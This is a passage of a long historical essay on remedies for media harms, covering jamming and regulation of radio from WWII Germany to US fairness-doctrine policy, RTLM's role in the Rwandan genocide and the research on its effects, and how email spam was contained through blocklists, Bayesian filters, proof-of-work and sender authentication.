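One weakness of the method is that sunspots also disturb other long-distance radio, including other Allied stations, so some of the effect may have come from those broadcasts. The distinction between coordinating and persuading is still useful. The BBC gave people who already opposed the regime the information they needed to act together, which is much easier than changing the minds of people who have spent twenty years listening to Fascist radio. Coughlin succeeded partly because many Catholics already trusted priests, and broadcasts from London could not provide that kind of trust.

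Jamming is the most direct technological fix for a broadcast. An engineer transmits noise on the same frequency, so listeners hear that instead of the speech. But a jammer near a town covers only that town, and each new frequency needs another jammer. The BBC sent the same programme on several frequencies at once. In the Netherlands, people built frame-shaped aerials that they could turn to weaken the jamming.

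The German government used policing as well as jamming to keep accurate news out. In September 1939 it made listening to foreign stations a crime, and courts could impose the death penalty on people who spread what they had heard. In occupied Poland and the Netherlands, the authorities confiscated most radio sets. Because jamming can block accurate news as easily as lies, it cannot solve the problem of propaganda until somebody decides which broadcasts to jam. Governments faced that decision again over Rwanda in 1994.

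Diplomats had tried an institutional remedy before the war, but it failed. In a League of Nations convention signed in 1936, governments promised to stop broadcasts that incited war or that they knew to be false. Unlike the Peace of Westphalia, which bound the rulers who had been fighting each other, the convention did not include Germany, Italy or Japan, and no one could make them comply.

### Rebuilding German radio

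When the Allies occupied Germany in 1945, they took over its radio stations and had to decide who should eventually run them. The Nazis had shown how a government could use a central system for propaganda, and commercial radio would have struggled in a ruined economy with few advertisers. The British put Hugh Carleton Greene, who had run the BBC's broadcasts to Germany, in charge of a station for their whole zone. The Americans set up separate stations in the German states they occupied. Bredow came back to help.

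By 1949 the western zones had a system of regional public corporations. Each had a council whose members came from churches, unions, employers' groups, universities and political parties, so that no single group could control it. Listeners funded the broadcasters through a fee on their sets, so the broadcasters did not depend on a minister for money each year. To seize German radio, a future chancellor would have had to win control of several corporations and of the people who appointed their councils.

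The design faced a serious test in 1960, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer founded a national television company controlled by his government. Several states sued, and in February 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the company was unconstitutional and that neither the state nor any single social group could dominate broadcasting. Adenauer gave up the plan. But broadcasting was never completely separate from the state, because political parties soon gained influence over the councils. In 2014 the same court limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on the boards of ZDF, a national public television broadcaster.

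In the Soviet zone, which became East Germany, the Communist Party controlled radio centrally until 1989. Listeners in East and West shared a language, a recent past and the same kinds of radio set. Comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the broadcasting rules, however, because East Germany also lacked free elections and independent courts. The councils in the West might also have given little protection without a court that Adenauer was prepared to obey.

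### What American regulators required

Congress passed the first US federal law on broadcasting, the Radio Act of 1927, in response to interference between stations. A court had ruled in 1926 that the government had no power to assign frequencies, and stations began to change theirs at will and drown each other out. The act created a commission to license stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Engineers were fitting transmitters with quartz crystals, which held them to a fixed frequency, but someone still had to decide which frequency each station could use. Interference is one of the clearest cases for a technical fix, since every listener can hear it, but it also needed regulation.

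The act also required a station that let one candidate for office use its microphone to offer the same opportunity to the others. The commission could not censor programmes, but it could decline to renew a licence. In 1930 it declined to renew that of John Brinkley, who had been prescribing his own remedies over the air in Kansas to patients he had never examined. He moved to a much more powerful station just across the Mexican border and continued broadcasting. Mexico did not close the station until 1941, after the countries of North America had agreed on how to share frequencies.

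Congress replaced the commission with the FCC in 1934 and kept the rule on candidates. An article in ProMarket notes that the FCC had authority over the telegraph and telephone as well as radio, and that its creation encouraged people to see concentrated media ownership as a problem that policy could solve. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld FCC rules that forced NBC to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC. After that, a private owner would have found it harder to do what Hugenberg had done in Germany.

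In 1949 the FCC set out what became known as the fairness doctrine, which required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial public issues and to give opposing views a fair chance. The broadcasters' code of 1939 had taken nearly the opposite approach, trying to keep controversy out of the time that stations sold. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Great Reckoning* draws a lesson about the limits of self-regulation from the reform campaigns of the 1940s. Coughlin's case only partly supports that lesson, because self-regulation did remove him, though it also silenced the unions.

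Political preachers stayed on the air under the Fairness Doctrine. According to the Cato Institute, three right-wing broadcasters, Carl McIntire, Clarence Manion and Billy James Hargis, were each on more than a hundred stations by the early 1960s. The historian Paul Matzko has described how John F. Kennedy's administration and its allies then used complaints under the doctrine to pressure stations that carried such programmes. A station that ran one might have to give a critic free time to reply, so dropping the programme was cheaper. A rule meant to add voices could therefore also remove them, depending on who complained. In the early 1970s a station that McIntire controlled in Pennsylvania lost its licence.

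By then most Americans got their news from television. It was the obvious candidate for a technology that could cure radio's harms, but it carried propaganda too. Dictatorships on both sides of the Cold War used it for that purpose as soon as they had the transmitters. In the United States, the journalist Edward R. Murrow did use television in 1954 to expose the methods of Senator Joseph McCarthy, but McCarthy had often appeared on television himself, and it was the Senate that finally censured him. American regulators did not expect television broadcasters to police themselves, and applied the fairness doctrine to them too.

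The FCC abandoned the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, shortly after President Ronald Reagan vetoed a bill that would have made it law. Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national the next year. In 1997 the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa reported that news and talk had grown to a much larger share of AM radio since the repeal, and they concluded that the doctrine had discouraged stations from covering controversy at all. The timing is consistent with the repeal causing this growth, but music was moving to FM in the same years, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made national programmes cheap to distribute.

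Later research found that counties more exposed to Salem, a chain of conservative Christian stations, gave Republicans a somewhat larger share of the vote, especially where many evangelicals lived. This is evidence of the programmes' effect, but it does not show how many of them would have existed under the old rule. The repeal was nationwide, so researchers have no stations still under the doctrine for comparison. Bringing the doctrine back might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because the FCC's authority over content rested on the scarcity of frequencies, and a cable channel such as Fox News does not need a frequency.

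## Radio in the Rwandan genocide and after

In the early 1990s few Rwandans had a television and many could not read, so most people got their news only from the radio. About nine in ten Rwandans were Hutu and most of the rest were Tutsi. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), an army led by Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda, and in August 1993 President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement with it. On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down his aircraft. Hutu extremists seized the government, and over the next hundred days soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, along with many Hutu who opposed the killing. One radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), encouraged the killers. American officials considered jamming its broadcasts and decided not to, so Rwanda also shows that an available technical fix may go unused.

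### What RTLM broadcast

RTLM, a private company whose founders included Hutu hardliners close to the president, went on the air in July 1993. One founder, the historian Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the state agency in charge of Radio Rwanda, the government's station. In March 1992 Radio Rwanda repeatedly broadcast a false report of a Tutsi plot to murder Hutu leaders, and attackers then killed hundreds of Tutsi in the Bugesera region. Nahimana lost his post and then helped set up RTLM, so removing him from one broadcaster moved some of the harm to another.

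The new station played popular music, took calls from listeners and soon had a larger following than Radio Rwanda. Its presenters called the rebels, and often Tutsi in general, *inyenzi* (cockroaches). After 6 April they called for the extermination of the Tutsi, described killing as self-defence and made clear that nobody would be punished for it. They sometimes told militias where to find particular people, and read out the number plates of cars in which people were trying to escape. They could also save a life, as in the case of a car mechanic, mentioned in the lawyer Jamie Metzl's *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (1997), whose captors let him go after RTLM called for his release.

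### Villages behind the hills

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in Kigali. He used terrain maps to calculate what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive the signal. The founders may have put the transmitters where they expected the most support, so he controlled for each village's altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitters, and compared villages only within the same commune, a district of about ten villages. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal.

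Nobody recorded how many people took part in the killing in each village. He used the number later prosecuted in the gacaca courts, local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try hundreds of thousands of suspects. The main calculation took this form:

log(people prosecuted + 1) = β × share of village with reception + terrain and distance + commune

The estimate of β was about 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a village with full reception would have had roughly 65 per cent more people prosecuted than a similar village with none. Few villages were at either extreme. A rise of one standard deviation in reception was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more participation.

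Militia violence also rose in villages without RTLM reception if many people within ten kilometres could hear the station. Militias travelled, and one killer recalled reinforcements arriving by vehicle from surrounding areas to lead the bigger operations. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover in violence by civilians outside the militias. In total, he attributed about 51,000 of the roughly 510,000 prosecutions, or 10 per cent, to the station. Among militia members the share was 29 per cent, and about three quarters of that came from spillovers. The militia figure is less certain because the spillover effect could plausibly be as small as about a quarter of the central estimate.

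Two checks support the result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which was less extreme than RTLM in 1994, had no measurable effect, so access to radio alone does not explain the violence. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception also reported that more of their children had died, particularly sons, in a household survey from 1999 and 2000 that did not depend on the courts. RTLM's broadcasts had less effect where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks this may be because they could read newspapers that disagreed with the station.

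### How much did the broadcasts matter?

The political scientist Scott Straus had already disputed the popular belief that RTLM set off the genocide and drew most of the killers into it. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of his 2007 article, he pointed out that the killing took place across the country, while the station probably reached only parts of it. He compared four possible maps of its coverage with the dates when violence began in about two thirds of the communes, and none fitted well. He may have been working from poor information. A technician had told the international tribunal that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was the weaker of the two, but according to government records that Yanagizawa-Drott obtained, it was ten times as powerful as the one in Kigali. Even on Yanagizawa-Drott's map, though, the average village had reception in only about a fifth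 of its area.

Straus also argued that the most inflammatory broadcasts on record came too late to have caused most of the killing. They date from mid-May onwards, and most of the killing took place in April. But the evidence is limited, because only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed definitely come from the first month.

Straus's best evidence is a survey of 210 convicted and self-confessed killers. When he asked whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 per cent of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. These answers can be reconciled with Yanagizawa-Drott's findings. If a broadcast persuaded one militia leader, who then recruited ten neighbours in person, all ten could truthfully say that radio had not led them to kill. Straus found that those who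 did blame radio had committed more violence and were more often leaders, although they may have been more extreme before they tuned in. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) he still called the effects "conditional and marginal". That is a reasonable description of 10 per cent of all participation, but it is harder to apply to nearly a third of militia participation, since the militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing.

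Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, raised a different problem, which is that a village's radio reception does not show who heard the broadcasts. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, noted that people elsewhere in Africa carried radios to the fields, and that Rwandan fields were often on slopes where reception was better. He also retold the story of a militiaman who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. People in villages with poor reception may therefore have heard nearly as much as their neighbours. Danning also tested whether reception helped to predict violence. He fitted the model to three quarters of the villages and tested it on the rest, repeating this with a hundred random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the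 model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4 per cent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 per cent of the time without it.

Neither point refutes the original estimate. Errors in measuring who listened would normally make a real effect look smaller, unless the errors were correlated with the violence. Communes alone account for 72 per cent of the variation in reception, so a modest effect of the small differences within communes would hardly improve predictions. But Danning's test does show that RTLM's coverage is a poor predictor of where the killing was worst. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, whose work he cites, found no link between coverage and the amount of killing when she compared whole communes, though she had earlier found that violence began sooner where coverage was better.

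RTLM seems to have worsened a genocide that the government was already organising by other means. The best available estimate of its contribution is ten per cent, but that figure is based on a single data set of prosecutions, not deaths.

### The aircraft that stayed at home

Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the small United Nations (UN) peacekeeping force in Rwanda, urged other countries to jam RTLM. The US Committee for Refugees made the same appeal on 3 May, and said American military personnel had told it they could jam the station almost immediately. US officials knew what the station was broadcasting. In *Rwandan Radios*, a note for State Department colleagues dated the same day, Mann (1994) described its output as hard-line Hutu and anti-Tutsi invective.

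Two days later Frank Wisner, the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, advised the White House against jamming. In his memo, which Ferroggiaro (2001) published for the National Security Archive, he suggested helping with relief instead. The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda* quotes him calling jamming "an ineffective and expensive mechanism" and reports that his reasons were the mountainous terrain and the safety of a slow aircraft.

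Senator Edward Kennedy asked again on 1 June, and the Pentagon set out its case in a memo now in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994). Officials said no ground station outside Rwanda could jam the broadcasts. The only suitable equipment was Commando Solo, an Air National Guard aircraft that cost about $8,500 an hour to fly and could hardly defend itself. It would have to jam the station around the clock until the massacres ended. Government lawyers thought the United States would break international agreements on transmissions if it jammed the station alone. If the UN did it, the Security Council would probably have to pass a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which permits the use of force. Either way, people would question the neutrality of whoever did the jamming.

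Jamming RTLM would have cost little for a government. At $8,500 an hour, a day of jamming would have cost $204,000 and a hundred days about $20 million. Another official estimate was $4 million for the whole operation, enough for about 20 days at that rate. In July the State Department was sending $19 million to the UN for the relief effort. If a hundred days of jamming had prevented everything that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM, it would have cost about $400 for each person kept from taking part.

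That is the most favourable case, and it was no longer possible by May, when Wisner wrote his memo. Most of the killing was over by then, so an aircraft would have had to arrive in early April to prevent most of the station's effect. Without the station, the government could still have passed its orders through officials, the army and Radio Rwanda. According to *Radio Television Libre des Mille Collines* (2019), RPF forces shelled the station on 18 April and one presenter lost a leg, but it kept broadcasting until July.

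Supporters of jamming RTLM could cite a day in mid-May when the station appealed for an end to the killing, apparently because a senior UN official was about to visit. Human rights groups reported a marked drop in deaths that day, and both the incitement and the killing resumed after he left. This suggests the broadcasts influenced the killing, but whoever told the presenters to appeal for calm may have given the militias the same order.

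Metzl argued that the legal objection was mistaken. Telecommunications treaties restrict interference with other countries' stations, and the UN General Assembly had condemned jamming in 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking Western broadcasts. But the Genocide Convention of 1948 makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime and commits governments to preventing genocide. The main treaty on civil and political rights also requires them to prohibit advocacy of ethnic hatred that incites violence. Metzl thought that jamming such incitement takes away no legitimate freedom, since nobody has a right to broadcast it. He also thought the refusal had less to do with the law than with reluctance to get involved in another African conflict so soon after American soldiers had died in Somalia.

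He later proposed a UN unit that would monitor dangerous broadcasts, answer them and, in extreme cases, jam them. The Security Council would have struggled to supervise such a unit in 1994, because Rwanda held a rotating seat and the representative of the government organising the genocide took part in the debates. The UN was still unwilling to jam extremist stations that September. According to a briefing in the US Department of Defense's *Rwanda Taskforce Documents*, it wanted to stay neutral and preferred to set up its own station to encourage refugees to go home.

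American officials soon became less cautious. When a Hutu extremist station began broadcasting against Tutsi from near Burundi's border with Zaire in 1995, Pentagon staff suggested that if local forces could not find and destroy it, the United States should help Burundi's government buy jamming equipment and learn to use it. In October 1997 NATO troops in Bosnia seized transmitters from Bosnian Serb television, which had been stirring up hostility towards them. The troops were already in the country with a mandate to enforce a peace agreement, which nobody had in Rwanda. Commando Solo had existed for years before the genocide, but no institution had both the authority and the will to send it.

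The RPF's military advance, rather than a better technology or an institution, stopped RTLM. The rebels captured Kigali on 4 July, and the station went off the air later that month as they took the rest of the country.

### The media trial

The UN Security Council set up a tribunal for Rwanda in November 1994. It became the first international court since Nuremberg to punish people for what they published or broadcast. In 2000 it sentenced an RTLM presenter, Georges Ruggiu, to 12 years in prison. In December 2003 it convicted Nahimana and another RTLM founder, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, along with Hassan Ngeze, the editor of an anti-Tutsi newspaper. Judge Navanethem Pillay told Nahimana that he had caused thousands of deaths "without a firearm, machete or any physical weapon".

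The judges did not have to decide how many people had killed because of the broadcasts, because incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it. Straus, who doubted that the broadcasts had a large effect, still thought the people responsible for them deserved punishment.

In 2007 the appeal judges upheld Nahimana's conviction only for RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April. They found that the earlier ones had stirred up ethnic hatred but had not directly called for genocide, and they cut his sentence from life to 30 years. On that reading, a government that wanted to jam RTLM for inciting genocide would have had to wait until the killing started. Félicien Kabuga, the businessman who had been the station's president, avoided arrest until 2020, and in 2023 judges halted his trial because he had dementia. Such trials might deter other broadcasters, but nobody has found a good way to measure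 whether they do, and in Rwanda they came too late to protect anyone.

### Radio dramas, state radio and appeals to rebels

In 2004 a Dutch organisation began broadcasting *Musekeweya* (New Dawn), a radio drama about two fictional Rwandan villages that fall into conflict. Young people from both sides fall in love and speak out against the leaders who want violence. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the drama in a field experiment published in 2009. She randomly assigned communities to listen in groups for a year to either *Musekeweya* or a drama about health. The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than any comparison based on where hills blocked radio signals.

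The drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, for example about the causes of violence, but it did change what they thought other people accepted, including intermarriage and open disagreement. Their behaviour changed too. At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Groups that had followed the health drama tended to leave the equipment with a local official, while those that had heard *Musekeweya* were more likely to discuss what to do with it and manage it together. RTLM may have worked in a similar way in 1994, by telling people what the authorities and their neighbours now expected of them. A minority of the killers Straus surveyed described its influence this way.

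Researchers had organised the listening groups, so people who heard the drama alone at home might have reacted less. Its effect could also depend on what listeners did afterwards. In eastern Congo, Paluck later tested a similar drama with an added talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it. People in areas that received the talk show discussed the subject more, but became less tolerant and less willing to help those they disliked.

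The new government, led by the RPF, removed ethnicity from identity cards and used Radio Rwanda to tell people to think of themselves only as Rwandans. In a 2019 paper, the economists Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand compared villages where hills blocked the station with similar villages where they did not. Ethnicity is a politically dangerous subject in Rwanda, so direct questions would have been of little use, and the economists used experiments instead. In one, participants tried to remember which of several people had made each of a series of statements. Somebody who sorts people by ethnicity will tend to confuse one Tutsi with another, or one Hutu with another, and such mistakes are hard to fake. People in villages with better reception attached less importance to ethnicity, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them face to face.

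Radio has also helped to weaken the Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group that began in northern Uganda in the 1980s and later moved into neighbouring countries. The group filled its ranks by abducting children. Stations in the region broadcast messages, often recorded by former fighters, that told those still in the group how to surrender safely. Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes (2020) used differences in reception caused by terrain, together with changes in the broadcasts over time, to estimate the effect of the messages. They found that more exposure led to more defections, fewer deaths and fewer attacks on civilians. Many listeners probably needed information more than persuasion, as with the BBC's wartime broadcasts to Italy. The messages also depended on an institution, because fighters had little reason to surrender without a credible promise of safety, such as the amnesty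 Uganda passed into law in 2000. In *Hate Radio*, Ross (2014) supported the broadcasts but warned that they might encourage other violence by militarising the area.

### The same transmitters under new management

These repairs all used FM radio, as RTLM had, rather than a newer technology. One used Radio Rwanda, the station whose false report had preceded the Bugesera massacre. The main change at Radio Rwanda between 1992 and the 2010s was in who ran it. German radio had changed just as abruptly in 1933, but for the worse.

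Radio still mattered, because without it a government could not have reached nearly so quickly the farmers who did not read newspapers. Hills that blocked RTLM's broadcasts from reaching some villages would have blocked peaceful ones too. Better transmitters would therefore have made both the genocide's propaganda and the later reconciliation programmes more effective.

Blouin and Mukand's result is good news only for those who trust the government that did the broadcasting. The RPF has run Rwanda since 1994, and its leader, Paul Kagame, won 99 per cent of the vote in 2024, according to the official count. Laws against "divisionism" and "genocide ideology" were meant to prevent another RTLM, but human rights organisations have documented their use against journalists and opposition politicians. In 2014 the authorities suspended the BBC's broadcasts in Kinyarwanda, the national language, after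 a BBC documentary questioned the official history of the genocide. A station that persuades people to stop thinking about ethnicity may also make it harder for them to complain if one group is treated better than another.

The risk would remain even if Kagame's government had only good intentions. Whoever governs Rwanda next will inherit a state broadcaster that can change how people see their neighbours, much as the Nazis inherited Bredow's.

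## How email spam was contained, 1994 to 2026

Nobody controls who can send email, which is the opposite of the problem with radio, where whoever controlled the transmitter held the power. The engineers who wrote email's basic rules in the early 1980s, for a small network of universities and laboratories, let senders write any return address. Sending a million copies of a message also costs little more than sending one.

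In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement for their help with the US green card lottery to thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, an early system of online forums. Readers were furious, but the lawyers found customers. Other advertisers were soon sending unsolicited bulk messages, or spam, by email. By mid-2004 the average email user was receiving about 80 spam messages and 45 real ones a day, according to estimates in Laurie and Clayton's *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*.

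About 45 per cent of the world's email was still spam in 2025, according to Kaspersky, a security company. But people who use a large email service now see very little of it, mostly because software hides it. Spam therefore supports the technological optimists better than print, newspapers or radio do. It is mostly a problem of cyber defence, since nearly everyone who gets an advertisement for fake pills from a stranger agrees that it is spam and can see whether a filter caught it.

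### Refusing mail from known spammers

Every machine that delivers email has a numerical Internet address. In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie and his colleagues began publishing a list of addresses that sent spam, and other groups, such as Spamhaus, soon ran similar lists. When a machine tries to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up the machine's address on such a blocklist and can refuse the message without reading it. The lists' operators find spammers partly by setting up email accounts that nobody uses, so any mail that arrives there is unsolicited.

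Blocklists catch spamming computers quickly. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied Storm, a botnet, or network of computers that criminals control through hidden software. The researchers checked one large blocklist every half hour and found that it listed 81 per cent of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of those listed later appeared within an hour and a half. After a computer was listed, most of the email domains it targeted accepted less of its mail, though many small domains seemed to have no effective defence.

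Once servers used the lists to refuse mail from spammers' own machines, spammers needed machines that weren't listed. Kanich and colleagues attribute the creation of large botnets partly to this pressure. This shifted some of the harm to the owners of infected computers, whose own mail could be blocked because of messages they had not knowingly sent.

### Filters that count words

A second kind of defence examines the message itself. Early filters used rules that programmers wrote by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) said he spent six months writing such rules. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of his spam and only 1.2 per cent of his real mail, but rules strict enough to catch the last few per cent of spam also caught more real messages. He got better results from a program that counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000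 real ones and worked out which words distinguished the two.

This method is called Bayesian filtering, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. Suppose that "refinance" appears in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of real mail, and that a new message is equally likely to be either. Out of 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 real ones, 200 spam messages and 10 real ones will contain the word. The probability that a message containing "refinance" is spam is therefore 200 out of 210, or about 95 per cent.

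Now suppose the message also contains "Thursday", which appears in 1 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of real mail. If the two words occur independently within each kind of mail, 1 per cent of the 200 spam messages, or two, will contain both. So will 10 per cent of the 10 real messages, or one. The probability of spam falls to two in three, or about 67 per cent. The same calculation in symbols is:

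P(spam) = (0.20 × 0.01) ÷ (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.10) = 0.002 ÷ 0.003 ≈ 67%

The result also depends on the share of mail assumed to be spam. If two thirds of all mail were spam, the same two words would give a spam probability of 80 per cent. These filters tend to be overconfident because they treat words as independent, when a message containing "special" is more likely to contain "offer". This does little damage as long as the message ends up in the right folder.

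Where to draw that line depends on how bad each mistake is. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes a filter that takes this into account. If losing a real message is *k* times as bad as reading a spam message, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). Graham thought that losing real mail was about ten times as bad for most people, which would put the line at 91 per cent, but he used 90. At 90 per cent, the message that contains only "refinance" goes to the spam folder, and the one that also contains "Thursday" reaches the inbox.

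Graham's full version used the fifteen most revealing words in each message, including words in the hidden routing information. It missed fewer than five spam messages in a thousand and blocked no real mail. But he was filtering his own mail with word counts from his own mail. He wrote a lot about programming, and one spam message got through because it mentioned several programming languages and a friend's name. He wasn't the first to try the method. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he traced the first papers on it to a 1998 conference.

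### Why filters have to keep learning

A filter with fixed counts soon gets worse, because spammers can test their messages against it. In the example, a spammer who discovers that "Thursday" looks innocent will add it and other harmless words to every message. Each word with the same counts as "Thursday" divides the odds of spam by ten, so a second one would cut the probability from 67 to about 17 per cent. Updating the counts solves this. Once "Thursday" appears in 10 per cent of spam as well as 10 per cent of real mail, it no longer changes the odds, and the probability returns to 95 per cent.

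Replacing a letter with a number gets a word past a filter with fixed rules, but Graham pointed out that the altered spelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original, because friends and colleagues never use it. Legitimate mail also changes, since someone who starts looking for a mortgage will want messages about refinancing.

This learning depends on users correcting the filter's mistakes. Graham wanted every email program to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. The large email services pooled the reports of all their users, so a few complaints about a new message could protect millions of people within minutes. They also trained models on the sender's history, the links and the layout as well as the words. In 2015 Google reported that less than 0.1 per cent of the mail in the average Gmail inbox was spam, and that less than 0.05 per cent of wanted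 mail went to the spam folder. In 2023 it added a model better at reading deliberately garbled text, and said that this raised spam detection by 38 per cent and cut false alarms by 19 per cent.

### What blocking does to a spammer's income

Spammers can survive on very few customers, but nobody knew how few until Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet. They ran eight machines that joined it as relays, passing orders from the criminals' servers to the computers that sent the spam. They changed the links in some of the messages to lead to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no payments, so the researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor went to the purchase page.

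Over 26 days the infected computers tried to send 347.6 million of these pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 24 per cent of them, 10,522 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages. Their orders would have brought in $2,732. The researchers handled only about 1.5 per cent of the botnet, so they estimated the whole campaign's revenue at roughly $7,000 a day, far below the millions a day that an IBM employee had claimed for Storm. They warned against applying their sales rate to other campaigns, and 28 orders is a small number to extrapolate from.

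Filters reduce this income by making each message less likely to reach a reader. A spammer breaks even when:

sales per message that reaches an inbox = cost per message sent ÷ (profit per sale × share of messages that reach an inbox)

At the time, renting a botnet cost a little under $80 per million messages. If each sale earned $50, an invented but plausible figure, the spammer would need 1.6 sales per million messages sent to cover that cost. The table shows what share of the messages that got through would have to produce a sale.

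| Share of spam blocked | Messages reaching inboxes, per million sent | Sales rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.00016% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 0.0016% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.016% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1.6% |

Gmail was already near the bottom of this table in 2008. Kanich and colleagues had Storm send its pharmacy spam to test accounts, and about 7 in 100,000 messages reached a Gmail inbox. Yahoo let through about 2 in 100,000 and Hotmail none. At Gmail's rate, a spammer who paid $80 per million messages would have needed sales from about 2.3 per cent of those that arrived to break even. That is slightly more than the 2.15 per cent response rate that American companies got from postal advertising.

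The spam continued because Storm's owners probably didn't pay $80 per million messages. At that price the 347.6 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what they earned, so the researchers suspected that the people who ran the botnet also ran the pharmacy campaign. Someone who already controls the computers can send more messages for almost nothing. Filters therefore protected people's inboxes but also encouraged spammers to send more, because a spammer could make up for a filter that blocked 99 per cent of messages instead of 90 by sending ten times as many.

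In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam cost society roughly $100 for every dollar it brought in. Rao and Reiley added that the cost would have been much higher without private spending on defences, so filters can be well worth their price even when the remaining losses are large.

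### Charging for computation

Filters work on spam after somebody has sent it. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making spam unprofitable to send by requiring the sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message. They doubted that a law could define junk mail, and they didn't want friends to pay postage.

The puzzle has to be fairly hard to solve and easy to check. In one version, the sender's computer must find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime number. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, one answer is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36 and 36 − 23 = 13. With a prime about 300 digits long, the sender needs roughly a thousand multiplications to find an answer, and the recipient needs only one to check it. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't reuse an answer.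 If each puzzle took ten seconds, a computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day, which is plenty for ordinary use but too few for spamming.

Twelve years later Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They first considered a spammer who buys computers and whose clients would pay up to a tenth of a cent per message. To make that business unprofitable, each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds, limiting a computer to 2,000 messages a day. The average computer sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit was about 33 times normal use. But spammers would buy fast machines while ordinary people kept their old ones, which reduced the margin to about 8 to 1.

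They then considered spammers who steal computers instead of buying them. With a million infected machines, spammers could keep sending as much as they did in 2004. Cutting spam to 1 per cent of real mail would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so every puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes. That limit would be only about four times average use, and many people are far from average. Records from about 50,000 customers of a British Internet provider showed that the limits would have inconvenienced between 5 and 13 per cent of them, because people often send their mail in a burst after switching on a computer.

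Adam Back, who had independently invented a similar puzzle called hashcash, objected that senders might need to solve a puzzle only the first time they wrote to somebody. Laurie (2004) replied in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the calculations but would add complications, and that puzzles alone could not be a complete solution. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers had made the idea unusable. This purely technological fix failed because it made the sending computer do the work, and that computer often belonged to a victim.

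### Proving who sent a message

Blocklists and filters could not stop a criminal from writing a bank's address in the "From" line. Engineers dealt with this by adding three checks, developed through Internet standards bodies and industry groups between about 2003 and 2015.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the server delivering a message is on the list. SPF often fails when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding server isn't on the list. Another weakness is that SPF checks a return address most readers never see.

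With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a bank's server uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each message, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key that the bank has published. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts on the way. The signature usually survives forwarding, but a criminal can sign a message with a key for another domain and still write the bank's name in the "From" line.

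The third standard, DMARC, closes that gap. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain the reader sees. The bank also publishes an instruction telling other servers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail, and it can receive reports about who is using its name.

Passing all three checks doesn't prove that a sender is honest. A criminal can register a domain that looks like a bank's, set up the checks correctly and pass them. Spammers were among the early users of SPF for that reason. The checks are useful mainly because they give each domain a reputation that others can't easily exploit, and filters and blocklists can act on that reputation.

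### What the law achieved

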